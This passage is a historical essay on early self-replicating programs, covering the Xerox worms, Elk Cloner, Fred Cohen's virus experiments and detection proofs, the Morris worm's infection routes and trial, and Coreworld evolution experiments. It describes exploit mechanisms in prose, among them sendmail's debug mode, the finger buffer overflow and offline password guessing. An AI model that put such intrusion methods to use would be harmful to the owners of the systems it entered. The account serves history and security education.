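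Nobody could tell which machines were still running segments, and some were behind locked doors. The researchers had worried vaguely about such a night and had given the worms an emergency stop. A separate control program sent a special message over the network that told every segment to stop, whatever it was doing. They all stopped, so the code that handled the message was evidently undamaged. The message could not repair the crashed Altos, which did not respond to the network, so someone had to walk to each of the "100 dead machines scattered around the building."

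A worm could also grow without any damage to its code. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable, and somebody disconnects the cable in the middle. Each segment loses contact with the other and starts a replacement on another machine. When the cable is reconnected, there are two worms, running on four machines in total. Shoch and Hupp had the segments exchange more information, and made a segment shut down if it repeatedly failed to receive messages from the others. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could restrict or stop a worm that grew beyond a set size. After the test period the worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month.

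The name "worm" came from John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), which features a "tapeworm" program that nobody can kill without destroying the network it lives in. A colleague pointed out the resemblance after the Xerox experiments had begun, so the novel supplied only the name. "Virus" had appeared in fiction earlier. Gregory Benford's story *The Scarred Man* (1970) has a program called VIRUS and a cure called VACCINE, and in David Gerrold's novel *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) a VIRUS program dials telephone numbers until it reaches another computer. Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), which Shoch and Hupp recommended to their readers, is about a program that spreads from computer to computer and becomes intelligent.

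### Elk Cloner

In 1982 Richard Skrenta, a high-school student in Pittsburgh, wrote Elk Cloner, the first virus known to have circulated among personal computers. Unlike the Xerox researchers, he asked nobody's permission. He had played so many tricks on his friends that they had grown suspicious of him, according to *1st PC virus a practical joke* (Jesdanun, 2007).

*The Program with a Personality* (Levy and Crandall, 2020) describes how Elk Cloner worked, based on the code that Skrenta had preserved. The Apple II had no built-in disk, so it started up from a floppy, which usually carried its own copy of the operating system, DOS. If the floppy was infected, Elk Cloner loaded into memory with DOS and attached itself to three commands for listing files or loading programs. When someone changed disks and typed one of these commands, Elk Cloner checked the new disk for its own mark and copied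 itself there if it found none.

Restarting the computer for every disk would have prevented this. In *Author of Elk Cloner Apple II virus interviewed* (Em, 2012), Skrenta said that people seldom did, so the virus "spread like crazy". He gave each batch of disks he infected a new serial number so that, if he later found an infected disk, he could tell which batch its copy of the virus descended from.

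The payload depended on how many times a disk had started the computer. From the tenth start onwards, most multiples of five triggered a different prank, such as inverted text, flashing text or a click from the speaker. After the fiftieth start, pressing the reset keys could bring up a poem that named Elk Cloner. The count returned to zero at the seventy-ninth start. Except for the poem, the effects looked like ordinary faults, and they disappeared when the user restarted. Skrenta's maths teacher found the virus on a disk, but he had no reason to think of a program that copied itself, so he accused Skrenta of breaking into his office.

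Elk Cloner was meant to be harmless, but it overwrote part of DOS that some disks needed to start on Apples with different amounts of memory. Those disks no longer worked properly, and others sometimes crashed.

How far Elk Cloner spread is uncertain. *The Program with a Personality* examined 9,368 images of old Apple II disks downloaded from the internet, excluding the copy from Skrenta's own website. The virus could have infected 2,422 of them but was on none. The collection reflects what people chose to keep and put online decades later, so it can't show how many disks carried the virus in 1982. The result is still evidence against a large, lasting epidemic, and Skrenta's own evidence came mostly from people he knew.

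### The letters to Dewdney

Elk Cloner first appeared in the press in Dewdney's March 1985 column, after Skrenta wrote to him about it. By then Skrenta found the prank juvenile, but he had never managed to get rid of the virus, which had infected all his disks and all his friends' disks. The program he wrote to remove it never worked as well as the virus.

Other readers described programs that stayed on one computer. Frederick Stahl built a world in the memory of an IBM 650, where creatures crawled along eating numbers and, when they had eaten enough, copied themselves, sometimes with random errors. He gave up after a sterile mutant ate the only fertile creature. Stahl's *1960* (2013) dates this work to the year before the game Darwin. Jim Hauser and William Buckley of California Polytechnic State University wrote Apple Worm, which copied itself through an Apple II's memory, partly visible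 on the screen, until it had erased everything in its path and crashed.

Ruth Lewart of New Jersey had accidentally caused an outbreak. Her teaching program used the ampersand to separate items on the screen. On the company's backup computer, the ampersand was a command to start a new background process, so the computer started processes that started more processes, until nobody could log on or off and the operators had to shut the computer down.

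The most alarming letter came from Roberto Cerruti and Marco Morocutti of Brescia, Italy, who had read about Core War in translation. They wanted a program that would pass from one Apple II to another, but were stuck until Cerruti realised that it should infect the disks and use the computers only to get from one disk to the next. They arrived at much the same design as Elk Cloner without knowing of it. They considered putting the program on disks in the city's biggest computer shop.

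Then they decided that the virus should be malignant. It would keep a count on the disk and erase the disk after 16 rounds of copying. The delay would let the virus spread before it destroyed itself along with the disk. Once the plan was complete, they saw its "awful evil" and resolved neither to carry it out nor to tell anyone.

They did tell Dewdney, who published it. He had opened the column by admitting that he hesitated to write down some of the possibilities because they were so horrifying. But he explained how the Italian virus would spread and when it would strike, and added his own idea of an infected disk that displayed advertisements for a cure.

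There were reasons to publish. Elk Cloner was two years older than Core War, so silence would not have stopped people from inventing such programs, and people who had never heard of a virus could hardly guard against one. But Cerruti and Morocutti had got the idea for their virus from Dewdney's first column, and only their scruples had kept it off the disks in the shop.

Dewdney thought it would be irresponsible not to ask for a remedy, so he invited readers to describe, in a page or less, a program called DOS DOCTOR that would stamp out such epidemics. He pointed out that this would be difficult because the copy of DOS running the computer might be infected, and it could alter or replace the clean copies on other disks.

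## Fred Cohen's virus experiments and the limits of detection

In 1984 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, proved that no program can recognise every virus without ever flagging a harmless program, so Dewdney's readers could not have written a DOS DOCTOR that did. Cohen had already released viruses on a shared computer, with the administrators' permission, to see how far they would spread.

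### Five runs on a Unix machine

Cohen had the idea in a 1983 class taught by the computer scientist Leonard Adleman, according to the university's account, *Computer Virus* (Zandi, 2014). Adleman was talking about a malicious program that someone had put on a shared computer at UCLA. Cohen realised that a program that copied itself into other programs would spread like a disease, and Adleman suggested calling it a virus.

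*Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) dates the idea for the first virus to 3 November 1983. The virus took eight hours to write on a busy VAX 11/750 running Unix. The administrators gave permission for the experiments within a week, and on 10 November Cohen demonstrated the virus to a weekly security seminar.

Cohen put the virus at the start of vd, a new program that drew a picture of how a user's files were organised. People learned about vd from the system's electronic bulletin board and tried it. On Unix, a program normally runs with the permissions of whoever starts it, so the virus could change that person's programs. Anyone who ran one of those programs gave the virus more files to change. As soon as an administrator with full rights ran an infected program, Cohen had full rights too. Animal had used its players' permissions in a similar way.

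Cohen took strict precautions. He carried out every infection by hand, and the virus did no damage and only reported back. It left traces so that it could not spread unnoticed. Cohen kept its code in separate encrypted pieces so that nobody else could use it, and he cleaned the infected files after the experiments.

In each of the five runs, Cohen gained full rights in less than an hour. The fastest took under 5 minutes, and the average was under 30. Cohen had expected the attack to succeed, but not so quickly. The virus infected even people who knew about the attack. Each infection took less than half a second, too short a delay for users to notice.

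Cohen's attack deliberately used only what the system was designed to allow, so administrators had no bug to repair. Five runs on one machine are a small sample, however, and because Cohen made each infection by hand, the times may not reflect how fast the virus would have spread on its own.

### Permission refused

When Cohen announced the results, the administrators banned all further security experiments on their system. The ban included work that might have made the system safer, such as keeping records to trace viruses and testing stronger password protection.

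Cohen wanted to test viruses on three other operating systems and a network connecting several of them. While he negotiated for permission, programmers built prototypes to show that the experiments were feasible. An experienced user of the TOPS-20 system needed 6 hours. A novice on VMS took 20 hours without help, and a novice on VM/370 took 30 hours with an experienced programmer's help. After several months, the administrators refused permission. Cohen had offered to let security officers watch everything, but the officer in charge would not even read the proposals. The administrators also refused to hand over old activity logs, even with the private details removed.

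Cohen called this a "fear reaction". These papers contain only his account, and the administrators had some reason to be afraid. They had agreed to the first experiments on behalf of all their users, some of whom evidently did not know that a virus might change their programs. They then learned that an ordinary user could take over the whole machine in five minutes, and they had no way to fix it.

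In August 1984 Cohen got permission to measure how people shared programs on a VAX, without releasing a virus. The paper gives figures for two systems. On one, a virus that had infected one of the five system accounts would have reached 160 users on average, about a minute after they logged in. From an ordinary user's account it would have reached 24 users and taken 600 minutes. A few people did most of the sharing, and protecting them would have slowed a virus greatly. Administrators were a particular danger because they tended to try new programs as soon as someone announced them. An easy remedy was for them to do everyday work from a separate account without special rights.

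Cohen also found that a virus could be very short:

| Version | Time to write | Length | Time per infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix, in the language C | 8 hours | 200 lines | 0.5 seconds |
| Univac 1108 | 18 hours | 260 lines | 20 seconds |
| Basic, for home computers and others | 4 hours | 100 lines | 10 seconds |
| VMS command language | 30 minutes | 9 lines | 2 seconds |
| Unix command language | 15 minutes | 7 lines | 2 seconds |

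### Why infection follows sharing

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), the journal version of the 1984 paper, defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a "possibly evolved copy of itself". The copy may differ from the original, and a program need not do harm to meet the definition.

Cohen argued that a virus can spread wherever a system has three ordinary features: users can share information, they can pass on what they receive, and the computer can treat any information as a program. If Alice shares programs with Bob, and Bob shares programs with Carol, a virus can get from Alice to Carol even if the two have never had any contact. In the same way, it can eventually reach everyone connected to Alice by any chain of sharing.

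Removing any of these features would limit the virus but also make the system less useful. Users who share nothing are safe, but they cannot benefit from each other's work. A computer that can only display files, and never change or run them, is also safe, but no one can write software on it.

Cohen thought limiting how far information can travel was more promising. In one scheme, every file carries a count of how often its contents have passed from one user to another. A program's output takes the highest count among its inputs, sharing adds one, and the system rejects anything above a set limit. With a limit of 1, Bob can accept a program that Alice wrote without worrying about whom Alice trusts. But tracking the flow of information exactly takes far too much computing. A system that estimates the flow instead has to be cautious, so it rejects more and more harmless files until users are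 nearly isolated again.

### Why secrecy rules do not help

Military computers already restricted the flow of information, but they did so to keep secrets. Under the Bell–LaPadula model, a standard policy for this, users cannot read files above their own security level or write to files below it, so secrets cannot move to a lower level.

A virus can spread upward under a security policy that lets users read files from lower levels but not write to them. A general is allowed to run a program that a clerk wrote, and a virus in that program then has the general's permissions and can change the general's files. A virus therefore spreads furthest when the least trusted user writes it. The policy prevents the virus from copying the general's secrets into the clerk's files, but not from altering or erasing those secrets.

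In July 1984 Cohen tested this on a Univac 1108 with a system of this kind. The test machine was separate and had one terminal, one printer and accounts made for the experiment. Cohen had never used an 1108, and the programmer who helped him had not used one for five years. The virus first infected a file after 18 hours of work. After 26 hours they showed about ten people how it spread from one user to another and from a lower security level to a higher one. It infected one file at a time so the audience could follow it.

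The opposite policy, which Kenneth Biba had proposed in 1977, protects files from tampering. Users cannot read anything less trustworthy than their own level or write to anything more trustworthy, so a virus can only move down. If a system enforces both policies with the same levels, nothing can move between levels, including a virus. Cohen pointed out that, oddly, only programmers with the lowest clearance can write programs for everybody under Bell–LaPadula.

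*Computer Virus Infections*, an internal US National Security Agency (NSA) article that the agency later declassified, treated the threat as real and noted that working viruses had taken 6 to 30 hours to write.

### Why no detector is always right

If viruses cannot be kept out, users will want a program that finds them. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, showed that a perfect one cannot exist. The proof assumes that there is such a program and derives a contradiction:

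1. Suppose D is a perfect detector. Given the text of any program, D always finishes, and answers "virus" if the program is a virus and "not a virus" if it isn't.
2. Write a new program, P, that contains D and runs it on P's own text. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can obtain its own text.
3. If D answers "virus", P stops without doing anything.
4. If D answers "not a virus", P infects another program.

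If D answers that P is a virus, P never infects anything, so it is not a virus and D is wrong. If D answers that P is not a virus, P infects other programs, so it is a virus and D is wrong again. A perfect detector always finishes, so D must give one of these two answers, and therefore no perfect detector can exist.

Alan Turing had used the same kind of argument in 1936 to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Improving the detector doesn't help, because even if a new version recognises P, someone could build another program around that version.

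Detecting viruses by watching what programs do, instead of reading their text, has a similar limit. Legitimate programs also do everything a virus does, such as opening and changing files. Cohen gave the example of a compiler that compiles a new version of itself, which makes it a virus under the definition. It "infects" only when it receives certain input, so predicting its behaviour requires judging that input, which is the original problem again.

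The proof shows that no detector can be right about every possible program, but it does not show how often a detector must be wrong or whether its mistakes will matter. Cohen gave a simple example of a useful detector. One of the paper's sample viruses begins every infected file with the line 1234567 so that it can avoid infecting the same file twice. A modified command for starting programs can refuse to run any file that begins with that line. The virus writer can evade this check by changing the line to 123456, and the defender can then look for the new line. According to Zandi, Cohen's first scanner worked this way and looked only for Cohen's own viruses.

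Cohen also suggested looking for events that are rare in normal use, and accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses. For example, a user whose programs suddenly affect many other people's files might be worth investigating. But an attacker who knows the threshold can write a virus that spreads slowly enough to stay below it. Removing a virus is also hard. If people keep using the system, infected programs can reinfect clean ones, and a virus that waits months before doing damage will be on the backups too.

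As Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, puts it, "impossible doesn't mean hopeless".

### One virus that no detector gets right

In *An Abstract Theory of Computer Viruses*, Adleman (1988) later defined a virus more abstractly, as a mathematical function that turns any program into an infected version. On a given input, the infected version either behaves just like the original, does the original's work and also infects other programs, or does some injury that is the same whatever the original program was. Adleman proved that recognising viruses in this sense is harder than Turing's problem, since even a hypothetical machine that could always tell whether a program will stop would not be enough.

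Both results concern all viruses at once, so they leave open whether a defender with a copy of one particular virus can always write a perfect detector for it. Cohen thought so, and wrote in 1984 that "no infection can exist that cannot be detected". *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) showed that this is not strictly true.

Their virus, W, contains a small routine that it runs on its own text before spreading. If the routine returns "yes", W stops. If it returns anything else, W makes a copy of itself in which a random program replaces the routine. In the first copy, the routine always returns "no", so W starts to spread.

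The random program could be anything, including a detector for W. If C is such a detector, some copy of W has C as its routine. If C classifies that copy as infected, the copy never spreads, so C has raised a false alarm. If C classifies it as clean, the copy spreads, so C has missed a case of W. The same argument applies to every detector. Chess and White's result is stronger than Cohen's proof that every detector gets some virus wrong, because it shows that every detector gets the same virus wrong.

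W would not spread well in practice, since a random program would usually break the copy. A scanner could also flag everything that looks like W. It would flag some programs that never spread, but Chess and White note that nobody would mind, because nobody has those programs on their computer. Neither proof rules out the scanner that real users need, which finds every version of a virus able to spread and hardly ever flags a harmless program that somebody actually has.

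Spinellis showed that reliably identifying a mutating virus is NP-complete even if its length is limited, so no known method stays fast in every case as the virus gets longer.

### What Thompson's compiler adds

Ken Thompson gave the lecture about the altered Unix compiler in October 1983, weeks before Cohen's first virus. Cohen described the compiler as a limited form of virus because it infected only new versions of itself and the login program. He did not know that Thompson had built it, but mentioned a rumour that the NSA had a working version. Thompson had first read about the possibility in an Air Force report.

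Thompson's hidden password poses a different problem for detection, because people usually check a program by reading its source code, and a compiler can contain something that its source code does not. Thompson explained this with a harmless example. Suppose programmers want the compiler to accept `\v` as a symbol for the vertical tab, character number 11. The existing compiler doesn't recognize the symbol, so they write the number 11 in the source code and compile it. The resulting compiler recognizes `\v`, so they can replace 11 with `\v` in the source. The number no longer appears there, but each new compiler inherits it from the one used to compile it. Thompson's hidden password survived in much the same way.

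As a defence, Cohen suggested writing a login program and a compiler so unlike the originals that the altered compiler would not recognise them. research!rsc describes a later and more systematic check called diverse double-compiling. The tester uses a second, unrelated compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code, which produces another version of the suspect compiler. The tester then translates the same source code with both the suspect compiler and the new version. If neither contains a hidden change, the two results should be identical, bit for bit.

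This is consistent with Cohen's proof because the test compares two translations of one program rather than judging every possible program. It would miss a hidden change only if both compilers contained the same one, which is unlikely if different people wrote them independently.

### Could a virus be useful?

Cohen's original paper included a useful virus. It asked the user for permission, compressed a program, and attached itself to unpack the program whenever someone ran it. Cohen estimated that it could save more than half the disk space that programs took up, though they would start more slowly.

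In 1991 Cohen proposed "maintenance viruses", which would copy themselves around a network and do routine jobs such as deleting temporary files. IT World Canada's *Viruses* describes his broader vision of programs that move through a network and recruit computers as they need them, so that the software lasts as hardware is added and removed. Cohen also offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful virus, but had not paid it when *Are There Good Viruses?* reported the offer.

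Vesselin Bontchev, a virus researcher at the University of Hamburg, asked members of an online forum why they disliked the idea. Bontchev's *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* (1994) sorts their answers into twelve objections. Some are practical:

- The author cannot control where a virus goes, or recall it to fix a bug.
- Antivirus programs will react to it, and people will waste time on false alarms.
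- It may break programs that refuse to run once something has changed them.
- An ordinary program could do the same job without copying itself.

Other objections concern the owners of the computers, who may not want a stranger to change their files. Asking for permission can cause trouble too. Bontchev imagined a virus that interrupts a hospital computer to ask whether it may infect a program that a patient's life depends on. In a real case, a lawyer with poor eyesight relied on software that enlarged text. A fairly harmless virus infected the computer, and the software's maker refused to help until the virus was removed.

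Someone had already released a compression virus, Cruncher. It prompted the user for permission, but the user had no way to refuse permanently. Ordinary whole-disk compression software worked better.

Cohen's maintenance virus fared better under Bontchev's criteria. It entered only computers where the administrator had placed an invitation file, and copies that did too little work deleted themselves. But it did not check who had created the file, and an attacker could easily have altered the virus. It also saved no work, because each computer could delete its own temporary files on a schedule.

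Bontchev thought some self-replicating programs could be acceptable. A good one would spread as a worm, leave other programs alone, enter a computer only on a signed invitation, prove its identity with cryptography and be called something other than a "virus". His best example was a system that gave each office computer the latest antivirus software when it connected to the network, if the user agreed. The Xerox worms were another example, though they couldn't check their own copies for errors.

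In Alive's *Interview with Fred Cohen*, Cohen replied that the maintenance viruses only did what people would otherwise have to do by hand, that whether a virus is good depends on its use, and that it was unethical to claim there were no benevolent viruses when examples had been published. His replies answer the claim that viruses are harmful by nature, which Bontchev did not make, but not the objection that a program without self-replication could do the work at less risk. A program that meets all of Bontchev's conditions is hard to distinguish from an ordinary software update, and most of the two researchers' remaining disagreement is about what to call it. WeLiveSecurity's *worms and leeches* (2008) observed that antivirus researchers still tended to react with distaste when the idea of benevolent viruses came back.

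### Should researchers publish viruses?

Cohen received complaints in the 1980s for publishing research on harmful viruses, and later for publishing on useful ones. Cohen had already defended such work in the 1984 paper, arguing that a ban on experiments would stop only people who obeyed it, and they were not going to do any damage. Cohen also rejected the view that every attack makes a system less secure, and wanted open, controlled experiments to find weaknesses before someone else did. Some people who helped evidently feared the consequences, since Cohen thanks them only by first name in the journal version.

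Bontchev objected that virus writers quoted Cohen to pass off their work as research, often without understanding the argument. Mark Ludwig, who published two books and a newsletter on writing viruses, had also written several viruses himself, and variants of many of them were spreading and doing damage.

The dispute continued after 2003, when the University of Calgary began teaching students to write viruses, and antivirus companies criticised the course. The textbook *Computer viruses from theory to applications*, which defends publication, is dedicated to both Cohen and Ludwig. The question came up again in 2026 over worms driven by language models.

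Cohen's papers explain the principle with sketches in an invented programming language, which a reader would have to turn into a real program. Withholding the finished code would have stopped people who could only copy and alter someone else's work, and the variants of Ludwig's viruses suggest that there were plenty of them. It would have delayed a determined person only briefly, since novices had managed to write a virus in 20 or 30 hours.

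Publishing the principle did not convince everyone of the danger. According to Alive, the US National Science Foundation turned down a grant proposal from Cohen in 1988 after poor reviews from other academics, who claimed that computer viruses did not exist and could not work on a system with memory protection.

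## The Morris worm of 1988

The same year Cohen's grant proposal failed, a worm overloaded many memory-protected computers in a single night. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released it on the evening of 2 November 1988. The internet, then mainly a research network, linked about 60,000 computers. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, the Purdue computer scientist Eugene Spafford called the worm the first major network-wide attack.

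### Four ways in

The worm could infect only VAX and Sun 3 computers running a version of Unix derived from Berkeley's. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) and *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) explain how it got into them, based on programmers' reconstructions of its code.

Two of the routes were flaws in programs that answered requests from the network. Sendmail, which delivered mail, had a testing mode that let a sender address a message to a program instead of a person, and the receiving computer would run that program. Many suppliers left this mode switched on, although several people had warned Berkeley about it. The other program, finger, gave out information about a computer's users. It set aside a fixed amount of memory for each request but never checked the request's length. An overlong request spilled into neighbouring memory, where the computer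 stored the location of the next instruction to execute. The worm's request changed that location so that a VAX would execute part of the request.

The third route was trust between machines. To save typing, users could list other computers from which they could log in without a password. Such trust was often mutual, so the worm read the lists on each infected machine to find others that would probably let it in.

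The worm also guessed passwords. Unix kept them in scrambled form in a file that anyone could read. The worm scrambled its guesses in the same way and compared the results, which left no failed logins in the security logs. It tried each user's name, forwards and backwards, then a list of 432 words and finally the computer's own dictionary. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) cites reports from some sites that these guesses broke more than half of their passwords. Because people reused passwords, a correct guess on one machine often opened an account on another.

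Whichever route it took, the worm first sent a 99-line program as source code, which the victim's machine compiled and ran. This program then fetched the main program in VAX and Sun versions, along with a copy of its own source code for the next victim. Because the worm needed a compiler on every machine it infected, administrators could stop it by renaming theirs. To avoid notice, the worm deleted its files, took the name of a common Unix program and replaced its running process with a new one every few minutes.

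The worm had no payload. It did not damage files or send passwords to anyone, and it used the passwords it guessed only to reach more machines.

### One copy in seven

According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's opinion in his federal appeal, Morris did not want copies to build up on a machine, because they would slow it down and reveal the worm. A new copy therefore looked for another copy on the same machine. If it found one, the two exchanged random numbers, and whether the sum was odd or even decided which one had to stop.

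An administrator could have exploited this check by running a fake copy that made real ones stop. To prevent that, Morris had one new copy in seven, chosen at random, skip the check and keep running. He expected these extra copies to disappear when someone shut the machine down, which typically happened every week or two.

A small example shows why that was far too slow. Suppose 21 new copies reach a machine every hour. This is a realistic figure, since the University of Pennsylvania logged 210 attempted infections in 12 hours, and one machine in Chicago logged more than 225 in seven and a half. Three of the 21 skip the check. Suppose the other 18 stop at once, and the computer divides its time equally among the programs that are running. A user's job that needs one minute of processor time then slows down as follows:

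| Hours since the first infection | Copies running | Time the job takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 minutes |
| 1 | 4 | 5 minutes |
| 4 | 13 | 14 minutes |
| 12 | 37 | 38 minutes |

The worm's copies affected a machine's other jobs only by competing with them. In Core War, a player with many processes got no more turns than a player with one. Unix had no such rule, so each new copy took processor time away from the machine's users.

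In reality, each of the other 18 copies stopped only after it had collected its lists of targets and accounts and tried the obvious passwords and ten words from its word list. If this took half an hour, nine such copies would be running at any moment, and more as the machine slowed down and the work took longer. The check also failed when several copies arrived within seconds of each other or when a busy machine took too long to exchange the numbers, so overloading a machine made the check less likely to work. A copy whose check failed kept running and never checked again.

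At the University of Utah, a machine infected at 11:49 pm reached a load average of 100 within about an hour, meaning that roughly 100 processes were waiting to run. Its normal load at night was below 10. Princeton's main computer reached 68 and crashed. Spafford thought the copies that skipped the check were probably the main cause of the overloading, while Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on faults in the check. The Utah figure supports the second explanation. If the check had worked and only one copy in seven had stayed, the machine would have needed about 700 infections in an hour to have 100 copies running.

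Each copy also attacked its targets in a random order, so several copies on one machine tended to attack different computers and spread the worm faster. The computer scientist Michael Rabin, whose work on randomness had inspired the one-in-seven rule, later said that Morris should have tried it on a simulator first.

### A warning that arrived too late

Morris soon realised the worm was multiplying much faster than he had expected. At Xerox, Shoch and Hupp had stopped their runaway worm with a single message over the network, but Morris had not built in a way to do this. He called a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 am with three measures against the worm. One dealt with the flaw in finger, which the people fighting the worm had apparently not yet found. But a computer that relayed the message was out of service for most of the crisis, and the warning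 took more than a day to get through.

Earlier authors had also lost control of their programs. Skrenta never got rid of Elk Cloner, but it spread only as fast as people exchanged disks. Morris's worm crossed the country in hours and disabled computers, although its code contained no instruction to do harm. Morris understood the worm better than anyone, but he could only ask strangers to stop it, over the network it was disrupting.

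Many administrators made matters worse by shutting down their mail, because they had heard that the worm arrived that way. This kept out news of how to stop the worm, which could still get in by its other routes. A warning that Spafford sent at 8:18 on Thursday morning did not reach the University of Maryland until nine that night.

Most of the people who defeated the worm were university programmers, and nobody had assigned them the job. A group at Berkeley published a repair for sendmail and the advice about renaming the compiler before six on Thursday morning. At MIT, students and staff worked through the following night to turn the worm's compiled code back into readable source code. They also ran the worm on two workstations, using a device to separate the machines from the rest of the network. They considered cutting the workstations off completely, but these relied on other computers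 for basic services, and building a self-contained system would have taken too long.

The worm was gone from most sites by Friday evening. The programmers then had to decide whether to publish the reconstructed source code. Cohen's critics had had a similar argument about publishing viruses. The MIT group explained how the worm worked but kept the code private, because anyone could have added a destructive line or two and released it again. Spafford also withheld the code but thought that secrecy could only delay its spread. By 8 December he knew of at least eleven reconstructed versions.

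On 8 November the National Computer Security Center held a meeting about the worm in Baltimore. Attendees concluded that an informal network of Unix experts had stopped it, and recommended a permanent crisis centre. Nobody set one up until after 29 November, when a break-in to a computer on a military network caused two days of confusion. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then founded the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, later called the CERT Coordination Center. At first it was responsible only for Arpanet and Milnet, two of the more than 500 networks that made up the internet. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, thought this was not enough, and its report *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) called for a group to coordinate security across the whole internet.

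### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

Most accounts say that the worm infected about 6,000 computers, a figure that comes from a guess about MIT rather than a count. On the Thursday evening, two MIT officials told a television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10 percent of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis, who were on the MIT team, call the 10 percent "a pure guess". Journalists applied it to all 60,000 computers, and some reported 6,000 as a minimum.

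Other sites could be very different from MIT. Ohio State University escaped because its known machines were of types the worm could not infect, while at the research institute SRI, the worm infected between a third and a half of about 120 machines. According to GAO, a Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet estimated a total of 1,000 to 3,000 infected machines. Spafford's estimate of less than 5 percent of machines also implies fewer than 3,000. But an early report from Stanford said the worm had reached most of the Unix machines on campus, and gave a figure of about 2,500. If that was right, the lowest estimates are too low. The evidence supports a total in the low thousands, and 6,000 is probably too high.

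The cost is even less certain. The Harvard researcher estimated it at between $100,000 and $10 million, mostly for lost staff and computer time. Two government laboratories, NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore, reported losses of $72,500 and $100,000. If both reports are correct, the total must have been higher than his lower figure.

### What Morris wanted

According to the Second Circuit, Morris wanted to show that computer network security was inadequate. He meant the worm to spread widely, use little computer time and go unnoticed. A friend later said that Morris had only wanted to see whether it could be done.

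In 1988 Spafford concluded from the code that the worm was no accident. Its author had designed it to infect as many machines as possible and to be hard to stop, though he might have released it too early. The 99-line program could fetch up to 20 files but used only three, which suggested plans for something bigger. Spafford also thought the author had not understood how fast the worm would multiply, because someone who didn't care would not have tried to limit the number of copies.

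Three years later Spafford still considered the motive unknown, and objected to people who excused the worm as a prank or a failed experiment. An investigation at Cornell had reported comments in Morris's code that suggested worse intentions. Some of the design is also hard to explain as a demonstration. About once in every 15 infections, the worm tried to send a message to a computer at Berkeley. This may have been meant to count infections or to throw suspicion on Berkeley, but a programming error prevented any message from arriving. Morris also released the worm from a computer at MIT to hide where it came from.

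These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a worm meant to show how weak security was would also have to spread widely and escape notice. The lack of destructive code and the attempt to limit copies are good evidence that Morris did not set out to disable computers. His efforts to hide suggest that he knew the computers' owners would object.

Morris's father, also called Robert Morris, had played Darwin at Bell Labs and written the program that nobody could beat. By 1988 he was chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, which held the meeting about his son's worm. He had also co-written a 1984 paper on Unix security, which, according to Spafford, found that simple guesses based on a user's name could break up to 30 percent of passwords. The worm tried such guesses, though this does not show that the father was involved. His Darwin program was better designed than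 the worm in one respect, because its copies inherited the number that had worked in earlier attacks, while the worm's copies started with no record of the machines it had already infected.

### What the law required him to intend

A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. In May 1990 the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The Act applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby damages information or prevents others from using the computers, causing a loss of at least $1,000 in a year.

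Morris argued on appeal that the word "intentionally" applied to the harm as well as the access, so the government had to prove he meant to stop people from using their computers. The Second Circuit disagreed in March 1991, ruling that the government did not have to prove he intended any harm. It found the statute's wording unclear and compared it with the 1984 version, which put "knowingly" before both the access and the harm. In 1986 Congress put "intentionally" before the access only, and the court took this change as deliberate.

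Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his permitted access, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and anyone on the network could use sendmail and finger. The court replied that he had not used either program for anything like its normal purpose, and that the worm had guessed passwords on machines where he had no account.

Under this ruling, an experimenter who deliberately entered other people's computers without permission was criminally liable for the damage, even if a mistake in the code caused it. Another appeal court rejected a similar argument about intent in *United States v. Sablan* in 1996 (cited in Kerr, 2003). A later version of the Act did vary the maximum prison sentence for a first offence according to the intruder's state of mind: ten years for intentional damage, five for reckless damage, and one for damage caused neither intentionally nor recklessly.

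## Coreworld, Tierra and Digital Red Queen: programs left to evolve

Every copy of Morris's worm ran the same code, so renaming the compiler stopped all of them. A worm whose copies differed might be harder to stop, because any copy that got past a defence would have descendants that could get past it too. In 1989, researchers in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in computers, began to test whether programs could evolve this way in simulated memories like Core War's.

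### Coreworld

Steen Rasmussen, a Danish physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and three colleagues used Core War's memory and instructions but left out the players. In *Core-Evolution*, Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (1989) called their simulator VENUS, in answer to Core War's MARS. They called this world Coreworld in the title of their 1990 paper.

The memory was a circular array of 3,584 addresses, which the simulator usually filled with random Redcode instructions. The researchers made three main changes to Core War:

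- When a MOV instruction copied something, the copy had a 5 percent chance of turning into a random instruction.
- New processes started at random addresses, so that activity never died out completely.
- Each address received a little processor time per round, and an instruction ran only if the addresses around it had enough between them. In a "desert", ten addresses together received enough for one instruction per round. In a "jungle", two did.

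Human-written programs did not last, whether the researchers had designed them or taken them from Core War. Changing a single instruction, or starting a stray process inside a program, was enough to stop it copying itself.

The researchers still started many of their runs with MICE, the winner of the 1986 Core War tournament. Its copies soon broke down, but some broken copies kept a working loop that copied one instruction over and over. These loops filled the memory with blocks of identical instructions, and eventually most of the loops disappeared too. The rest of the run depended on the mixture of instructions they left behind.

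In one jungle the mixture was mostly MOV and SPL. The MOVs copied MOVs and SPLs, and the SPLs started new processes that kept both kinds running. After about 100,000 rounds the memory held more than 800 of each, together filling over a third of all addresses. The mixture spread through memory and survived almost any random change because no single instruction in it was essential. But it never copied itself exactly, and it had nothing like the separate description in von Neumann's machine.

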